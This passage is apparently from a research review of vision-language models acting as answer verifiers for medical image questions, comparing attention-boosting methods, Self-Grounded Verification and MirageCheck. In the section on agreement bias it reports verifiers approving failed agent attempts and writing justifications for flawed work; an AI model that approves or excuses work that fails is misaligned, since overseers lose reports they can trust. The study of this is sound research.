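All values are changes in percentage points. Marking the region made the verifiers reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. If their only problem had been failing to find the evidence, we would expect marking it to reduce false acceptances much more than correct ones.

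However, the sample of 194 model-question pairs is too small to settle the matter. The percentages are consistent with 131 incorrect and 63 correct candidates, with marking removing a net 10 acceptances of incorrect candidates and 4 of correct ones. One acceptance more or fewer among the correct candidates would move the discrimination figure by 1.6 points, more than the whole estimated gain. The pairs also come from only 42 groups of images, so they are not independent observations.

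The test could have missed a useful improvement from marking the region. The six verifiers' average balanced accuracy is 55.2%, which corresponds to a discrimination of 10.4 points. If the verifiers in this sample started near that average, a gain of 11 points, the top of the interval, would roughly double their discrimination but raise their balanced accuracy only to about 61%. The interval is therefore good evidence that marking the region doesn't make these models reliable verifiers.

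The researchers conclude that verification takes more than locating the relevant pixels. That is fair if they mean that marking the region isn't enough by itself, but it would be too strong to conclude that locating the region has no effect.

The cropping result rules out more, because the top of its interval is a gain of 4.34 points in discrimination, or about 2 points in balanced accuracy. But cropping removes context that the verifier may need. In the X-ray example, a close-up of the fluid doesn't show which side of the chest it is on. Cropping could improve attention to the fluid and still make the verdict worse. The missing context might be why the verifiers rejected so many correct candidates.

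We also don't know whether the marks changed the verifiers' attention. A coloured box may attract attention to its outline without making the model use what is inside. Before treating a null result as evidence against under-attention, researchers would need to show that the mark made the model rely more on the region. They could test this by hiding the region in marked and unmarked images and comparing the effects on the verdict.

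### Supplying the fact that settles the question

The third experiment gave the verifier evidence in words. Jin and colleagues chose 40 square SLAKE images, each with one clear box, and asked whether the centre of the box was left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. Five models judged both possible answers for each image, giving 400 judgments per condition, half of them on correct answers.

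In one condition, the verifier received no added fact. In another, it received the true coordinate on the axis that the question was about. A box centred 30% of the way across the image, for example, must be left of the midpoint. In the third, it received the true coordinate on the other axis, which is irrelevant because a box's vertical position doesn't show whether it is on the left or the right. This condition controls for the effect of adding a coordinate to the prompt.

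| Added fact | Correct verdicts, out of all 400 | Accuracy of readable verdicts, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.25% | 54.80% |
| Irrelevant coordinate | 44.25% | 52.88% |
| Deciding coordinate | 57.25% | 60.42% |

Adding the deciding coordinate raised the share of correct verdicts by 9.00 points compared with adding no fact (95% interval 4.75 to 13.25) and by 13.00 points compared with adding the irrelevant coordinate (8.75 to 17.00). The verifier did better when the added fact distinguished the candidate from the alternative, so having more text or more true information doesn't explain the gain.

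However, part of the gain may come from clearer replies. Among readable verdicts, the reported gain over the no-fact condition is only 5.6 points. The researchers chose to count correct verdicts out of all 400 attempts after seeing how many outputs were missing, and they call this measure exploratory.

Even this smaller gain is uncertain, because the figures for the condition with no added fact are inconsistent. The reported 48.25% of 400 replies is 193 correct verdicts. Divided by the 332 explicit verdicts in the table, that gives an accuracy of 58.1%, not the reported 54.80%. If 58.1% is right, the gain is only about two points. The advantage remained when the researchers counted missing outputs in the least favourable way, but they treated only 4 outputs as missing in the condition with no added fact, although 68 replies had no explicit verdict. This discrepancy doesn't affect the advantage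 over the irrelevant coordinate.

When the text gave the deciding coordinate, the verifier no longer needed the image, because it only had to compare that number with the midpoint. Yet only 57% of its attempts gave the correct verdict, and only 60% of its readable verdicts were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the most important result for the lazy-verifier explanation, because many of these errors must have a cause other than too little attention to the image.

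That cause could lie in the step from evidence to verdict. A verifier may have the right coordinate but fail to compare it with the midpoint, or make the comparison and still accept a candidate that contradicts the result. Confusion about the coordinates could also cause some errors. In many image formats, vertical coordinates increase from top to bottom, so a small value means a high position. Medical models may also confuse the left of the picture with the patient's left. None of these explanations depends on how much weight the model gives the image.

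The experiment is narrow, however. Its questions concern the position of a box in 40 images, and most medical questions don't reduce to one number. The facts came from human annotations, so the result doesn't show that a model could find equally useful evidence in the image by itself. The verifier's failure to use a written number also doesn't rule out that it pays too little attention to the image when it has no number.

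### A task where more attention helps

Too little attention to the image seems to cause errors in some checking tasks. Shi and colleagues built a swap test from 800 pairs of similar images, mostly mathematical diagrams, in which an edit changes the right answer. A model reasons about the first image. The researchers then replace it with the second, add a phrase such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and let the model continue. The two images have the same resolution, so the number of image tokens doesn't change.

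After the swap, the input contains only the second image. The model can't compare the two images, but it can notice that its earlier reasoning doesn't fit the new one, so the task is much like checking a wrong answer.

The researchers tried to help the model in two ways. They either doubled the attention weights on image tokens in every layer and head while the model continued, or put the request to look again in a new user message. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. The "Thinking" version writes longer reasoning before it answers.

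| Condition | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer, no earlier reasoning | 69.1 | 76.0 |
| Swap, with the phrase in the model's own reasoning | 46.6 | 36.6 |
| Same, with attention to the image doubled | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| Swap, with a request from the user | 58.2 | 67.5 |

Doubling attention recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for the Instruct version and almost half for the Thinking version. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between low attention and errors, because the answers improved when the researchers changed the attention weights.

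Attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation even here, because the user's request helped more than doubling did, and the measured attention shares don't account for its effect. Shi and colleagues emphasise that attention to the image rose more after a user's request than after the model's own phrase. But in the largest Thinking model, with 235 billion parameters, this was partly because attention started lower before the request, and the levels afterwards were similar. At layer 57, the average score was 1.21 after the user's request and 1.20 after the model's own phrase, while accuracy across the benchmark was 85.4% and 34.1% respectively. At layer 55, the scores were 2.85 and 2.41. Something other than the amount of attention in these layers must have made much of the difference. Perhaps a new user message led the model to treat its earlier reasoning as open to question.

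The medical verifiers also face a different problem from the model in the swap test. That model usually gets the second image right when it starts afresh, so it can use the information in the image tokens, but its long reasoning about another image interferes. Giving the image more weight relative to that text should help. A medical verifier has only a short candidate answer to check, and when that answer is wrong, the model already misjudged the same image when it generated the answer. More attention to the image would help only if it revealed something the model had missed or misread the first time.

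Some false acceptances may still be of that kind. If they were a modest minority, marking the region could correct them without the effect showing clearly in a sample of 194. The replacement test wouldn't identify them either, because the verifier can still accept after the image is replaced, whether it ignored the fluid, misread it, or found the same fluid in the neighbour.

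## Making the verifier look, and making it test the answer

If verifiers accept wrong answers because they give the image too little weight, giving it more should help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers already have methods for this, because they have long tried to stop vision-language models from describing objects that aren't there. In their later version, Jin and colleagues applied two such methods to the medical verifiers. They also tried remedies based on a different diagnosis, that the verifier looks at the image but doesn't use it to test the answer.

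### Two ways to strengthen the visual signal

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *ClearSight*, change the attention scores before softmax turns them into weights. In layers 8 to 15 of LLaVA-1.5, they replace the score $z_{ij}$ between a position $i$ in the user's instruction and an earlier position $j$ with

$$z'_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1.15\, z_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is an image token} \\ 0.90\, z_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is in the system prompt} \\ z_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

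The system prompt is the fixed text at the start of the input. In each layer, the method changes only the half of the heads that already give the image the most attention.

In the first section's example, the image tokens had scores of 2, 0 and 0 and the text tokens had scores of 1 and 0. Multiplying the image scores by 1.15 turns the 2 into 2.3 and raises the image attention share from 0.72 to 0.76. But it would also turn a score of −2 into −2.3, so an image token with a negative score loses weight. Whether the method increases attention to the image therefore depends on the signs of the image scores.

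Yin and colleagues chose these layers because gradient-weighted attention suggested that image information reaches the instruction there. They also found that the image received less attention than the system prompt in these layers, and took this as a sign that the model was neglecting the image. This is weak evidence, because the system prompt attracts attention for other reasons. A supplement to *CausalLens*, a later method, reports that system prompt tokens act as attention sinks and receive more than 60% of the attention.

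Still, the method worked on the task it was designed for. On POPE, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.8% to 89.6% when the absent objects were random, and from 77.6% to 80.1% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph. The correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", so a model can't gain accuracy just by saying "no" more often. Raising the multiplier above 1.25 made the results worse.

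Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalLens*, change what the heads produce instead of their scores. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it splits exactly into three parts:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in \text{system}} \alpha_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

CausalLens picks out heads whose attention varies strongly across the image, on the assumption that these heads select relevant patches. In layers 10 to 20, it shifts their outputs towards the image part and away from the system-prompt part. On one set of POPE questions, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 88.9% with CausalLens and 88.1% with ClearSight.

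### Stricter verifiers, but no better ones

The table shows how the two methods affected the medical verifiers, averaged over the five datasets. The false rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 72.9% | 16% | 55.5% |
| With ClearSight | 63.2% | 27% | 54.9% |
| With CausalLens | 64.0% | 26% | 55.0% |

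ClearSight and CausalLens both made the verifiers reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. They did almost exactly as well as turning a random 13% of the unmodified verifier's acceptances into rejections, without using the image to choose which ones. This random change lowers the false acceptance rate from 72.9% to about 63% and the rate of accepting right answers from 84% to about 73%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 54.8%.

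Jin and colleagues also break the results down by model, and those figures differ slightly from the ones by dataset. The two breakdowns should give the same averages, since both cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over the six models, ClearSight's false acceptance rate is 69.9%, against 71.0% for the unmodified verifiers, so it barely made them stricter. Balanced accuracy falls slightly in both breakdowns.

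The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Unmodified | ClearSight | CausalLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 46.4% | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 68.2% | 45.5% |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 64.6% | 57.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 71.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 92.1% | 88.4% |

ClearSight raised Qwen3-VL's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. CausalLens lowered that rate and raised the model's balanced accuracy by 1.5 points, the largest gain either method achieved. Phi-4-multimodal became much stricter with both methods, but its balanced accuracy fell by 2.3 and 3.2 points.

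Neither method had much effect on Gemma 4. That may mean that more attention to the image doesn't help, or that the methods failed to increase it. Yin and colleagues developed ClearSight on older models, and Gemma 4's sliding attention window may interfere with it. Jin and colleagues don't report whether either method made the verdicts depend more on the image, which makes the experiment a weaker test of the cause. It is most informative for models like Phi-4-multimodal, whose verdicts clearly changed without getting better.

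*Same Attention, Different Truths* reports that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong attention in a model's middle and late layers. Too little attention may therefore not be the usual problem, and strengthening the visual signal could also reinforce a misreading.

### Hiding the candidate

Perhaps the verifier fails because it can see the candidate answer and tends to agree with it. Jin and colleagues tested this by having each model answer the question again in a fresh context, without the candidate, and comparing the two answers. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it.

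A more detailed analysis covers 1,503 wrong answers. The second time, the model corrected 125 of them (8.3%), repeated the error in 1,138 (75.7%), and gave a different or unclear answer in 240 (16.0%). The share of repeated errors is lower than 79.0%, perhaps because the researchers first set aside the new answers that a second scoring found correct.

Accepting a candidate whenever the new answer matches it is therefore a poor way to verify. This method had a false acceptance rate of 89.6% and a balanced accuracy of 52.6%, worse than the ordinary verifier.

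Some of this repetition is inevitable. If a model receives the same image, question and prompt and always picks the most likely next token, it will give the same answer every time. The result therefore doesn't show that a verifier is unaffected by seeing the candidate.

Lazy verification could explain only some of the wrong approvals. A model that answers the question again is acting as a generator, so it should attend to the image as much as generators normally do. When its first answer was wrong, it usually gives the same wrong answer again. A verifier that attended to the image as much and reached the same answers would still approve about three quarters of the wrong candidates.

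### Agreement bias and Self-Grounded Verification

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied a different kind of verifier, which used screenshots and a list of a software agent's actions to judge whether the agent had completed a task on a website or a computer. The models approved far too many failed attempts, a tendency the researchers call agreement bias.

In one type of task, the agent has to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searches for the product and puts the first result in the basket without sorting by price. The verifier approves. Andrade and colleagues argue that the model contains knowledge of what the task requires but doesn't use it when judging a finished attempt. Asking for reasoning before the verdict didn't solve the problem, because the models wrote justifications for flawed attempts.

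Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, has two steps. The model first sees only the task and some initial information, such as the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then judges the actual attempt with that description in its input. In the shopping example, the description might mention sorting by price, which would make the missing step easier to notice.

The table shows how often some of the verifiers approved about 1,300 attempts.

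| Verifier | Failed attempts approved | With the extra step | Successful attempts approved | With the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

These verifiers got better at telling success from failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy, for example, rose from 74.5% to 82%. When the verifier supervised an agent as it worked on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, the agent completed 54% of the tasks, up from 46% with an ordinary verifier and 45% with none.

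Agreement bias also appeared when the agent and the verifier came from different model families, so a model's preference for its own answers can't be the whole cause. GPT-5 approved far fewer failed attempts than the weaker models did, which suggests that the bias depends partly on the verifier's ability.

Jin and colleagues adapted the method by having the verifier write down what it sees in the image before it sees the candidate. Balanced accuracy rose from 55.5% to 57.8%, and false acceptance fell to 58.9%. These gains are much smaller than those on web tasks. One likely reason is that the first step with an X-ray requires reading the image correctly, which may be where the model went wrong as a generator. On a web task, the model can work out that finding the cheapest product means comparing prices without reading anything difficult on the screen.

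### MirageCheck on one X-ray

Jin and colleagues propose MirageCheck, which turns the candidate into a smaller question that can be answered from the image. It applies only to candidates the verifier has already accepted and uses the same model throughout, in fresh contexts.

Suppose the verifier has accepted "right" as the side of the effusion. To produce a rival answer, the model first answers the original question again without seeing the candidate. In this example, the rival answer is "left". Three stages follow. The replies in this table are invented.

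| Stage | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The two answers, without the image | "Which side marker, L or R, is on the same side of the picture as the fluid?" |
| Measure | The image and this question, without the answers | "The marker on that side is L." |
| Bind | That sentence and the two answers in random order, without knowing which is the candidate | "Left" |

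The sentence supports the rival, so MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance. It would have kept the acceptance if the sentence had supported "right". The rival only helps to find a question on which the two answers disagree, and doesn't count as a vote against the candidate.

Hiding the answers during Measure is meant to stop them from influencing what the model reports. It doesn't help if the model misreads the marker. MirageCheck also never changes a rejection into an acceptance, so it can lower the false acceptance rate but can't correct the verifier when it rejects a right answer.

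### How much better it is

| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified verifier | 72.9% | 16% | 55.5% |
| Self-Grounded Verification | 58.9% | 26% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 38% | 61.2% |

MirageCheck is the best of the methods tested, but it is still far from reliable. Its balanced accuracy is 61.2%, and it rejects more than a third of correct answers.

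Jin and colleagues state that false acceptance is 14.6 points lower than with Self-Grounded Verification. This matches their results by model, which average 59.4% and 44.8%, but the averages in the table differ by 19.4 points. The gain in balanced accuracy also differs, at 3.5 points in one set of results and 2.6 in the other. It's safer to quote the smaller gains until someone explains these differences.

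On MedXpert-QA, the dataset of expert-level questions, MirageCheck made the verifiers reject more answers but didn't make them more accurate. False acceptance fell from 76.1% to 42.2%, while balanced accuracy went from 52.0% to 51.8%. Together, these figures imply that the verifiers rejected about 54% of the right answers when using the method. Perhaps one visible detail is seldom enough to check an answer to such questions, or perhaps the models couldn't read the details they needed.

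On PMC-VQA, where MirageCheck did best, the researchers compared it with two simpler ways of withdrawing acceptances. One withdraws them at random, and the other withdraws an acceptance whenever the model gives a different answer after the candidate is hidden.

| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified verifier | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Random withdrawal | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% |
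| Withdrawal on disagreement | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

The random control was supposed to withdraw as many acceptances as MirageCheck, but its figures imply that it withdrew only about 9%, while MirageCheck withdrew at least 19%. The comparison still holds, because withdrawing more acceptances at random would only have moved balanced accuracy closer to 50%.

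Simple disagreement withdrew 10.5% of the false acceptances and 4.5% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. MirageCheck withdrew 44% and 19%, nearly the same ratio. Its advantage is that it withdraws about four times as many acceptances without becoming less selective.

It isn't clear where these extra withdrawals come from. As described, MirageCheck needs a rival answer that differs from the candidate, but answering the question again gave a different answer for only about a tenth of the false acceptances. The described steps also total five calls to the model, including the original verdict, while the researchers report an average of 9.2 on two of the datasets. The program may generate several rivals, or count smaller differences as disagreements. Without its code, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the visual check.

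Extra calls alone don't seem to explain the gain. The researchers also had the ordinary verifier judge each candidate nine times and took the majority verdict. On the cases where every method gave a verdict, the error rates imply a balanced accuracy of 56.6% for the majority verdict and 59.7% for MirageCheck, but those cases were fewer than half of the 2,400.

### Which parts of the check matter

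On a subset of PathVQA, removing either the Contrast or the Measure stage from MirageCheck lowered its balanced accuracy and raised its false acceptance rate. The full method had a balanced accuracy of 58.3% and a false acceptance rate of 53.0%. These became 53.5% and 72.4% without Contrast, and 54.6% and 68.8% without Measure.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers put nothing in place of the missing stage, and without Contrast, Measure has no question to answer. The results without Contrast are almost the same as the ordinary verifier's on PathVQA (53.5% and 73.8%), so this version probably did little more than repeat the original verdict. For the version without Bind, the paper's table gives a balanced accuracy of 45.4%, which is worse than chance, but its text gives 54.6%.

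Another experiment kept all the stages and changed only the information each one received. False acceptance rose by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.6) when the model was given both answers during Measure. It rose by 1.1 points when the model was told during Bind which answer was the original candidate, but that interval included zero. Hiding the answers while the model reads the image therefore seems to help a little, but it accounts for only a small part of the difference between MirageCheck and an ordinary verifier.

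The researchers also tested whether the rival answer works better as a vote or as a source of questions. On VQA-RAD and SLAKE, using it as a vote left accuracy unchanged at 63.0%. Using the recorded observation to choose between the answers raised accuracy to 64.3% and lowered false acceptance from 63.2% to 48.3%. But the model making this choice could also see the reasoning behind the rival answer, so the observation may not account for all of the improvement.

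### Questions a model writes for itself

MirageCheck relies on the model to write a good question about its own answer. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an independent study by a different team from the one behind CMID, gives some reason to doubt that models can do this well. In the study, Qwen2.5-VL-3B checked its answers and tried again whenever it rejected one. It either judged the answer directly, with one of five prompts, or first wrote and answered one to three questions of its own. The table shows final accuracy.

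| Way of checking | VQA | ScienceQA | TableVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement, range over five prompts | 47.2–52.4% | 81.6–82.2% | 55.0–57.0% |
| One question | 51.7% | 81.4% | 53.7% |
| Two questions | 50.6% | 80.9% | 52.1% |
| Three questions | 50.2% | 80.6% | 51.4% |

Each extra question lowered accuracy on all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the questions inherit the model's original uncertainty and may distract it from what the user asked. MirageCheck might avoid some of these problems because it builds its question from a disagreement between two answers and hides both answers while the model looks at the image. *When to Rethink* doesn't test that combination.

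The researchers' own method, MOTIVE, drops the self-written questions. It trains the model on answers labelled right or wrong, and then averages the probability of "yes" over five fixed checking prompts. They justify the averaging with a bound on the expected squared error of the average:

$$\text{error} \le \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of prompts, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of a single prompt's error, and $\rho$ is the highest correlation between the errors of two prompts. With five prompts and uncorrelated errors, the bound is $0.2\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, it is $0.84\sigma^2$, so averaging helps very little.

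If all five prompts lead the model to the same misreading of an X-ray, their errors are highly correlated. The bound also assumes that the estimates are unbiased, but the untrained medical verifiers are heavily biased towards accepting answers. Training on labelled answers may correct some of this bias.

Zhu and colleagues report that MOTIVE does better than earlier methods on five benchmarks, including SLAKE, but these results give little evidence about the cause of the improvement. Their experiment with self-written questions doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, and neither that experiment nor the training method manipulates how much the model uses the image. A better verdict could come from better use of the image, better judgement of the text, or a better threshold for acceptance.

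### Feeding the verdict back

Jin and colleagues also tested using the verdicts to improve a system's answers in a loop of up to five turns. The model answers, the verifier judges the answer, and the next call to the model includes the previous answer, the verdict and the verifier's explanation. If the verifier wrongly accepts the answer "right" and explains that fluid is visible on the right, the next call includes an argument for the model's mistake.

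With the ordinary verifier, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers became right, depending on the dataset. Between 66.9% and 96.0% were still wrong when the verifier approved them. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

With MirageCheck, the share of initially wrong cases in which the verifier approved a wrong answer at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, though for MedGemma it rose on three of the five datasets. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. Better verdicts kept the loop from doing harm, but on average they didn't lead the models to more right answers.

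This happened even though the prompt for each new answer told the model to "look at the image again carefully". If carelessness were the main problem, a rejection followed by that instruction should correct many errors. The average may hide some corrections, because MirageCheck also rejects many right answers, which the model may then replace with wrong ones. The prompt could make such replacements more likely, since it asks for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict was.
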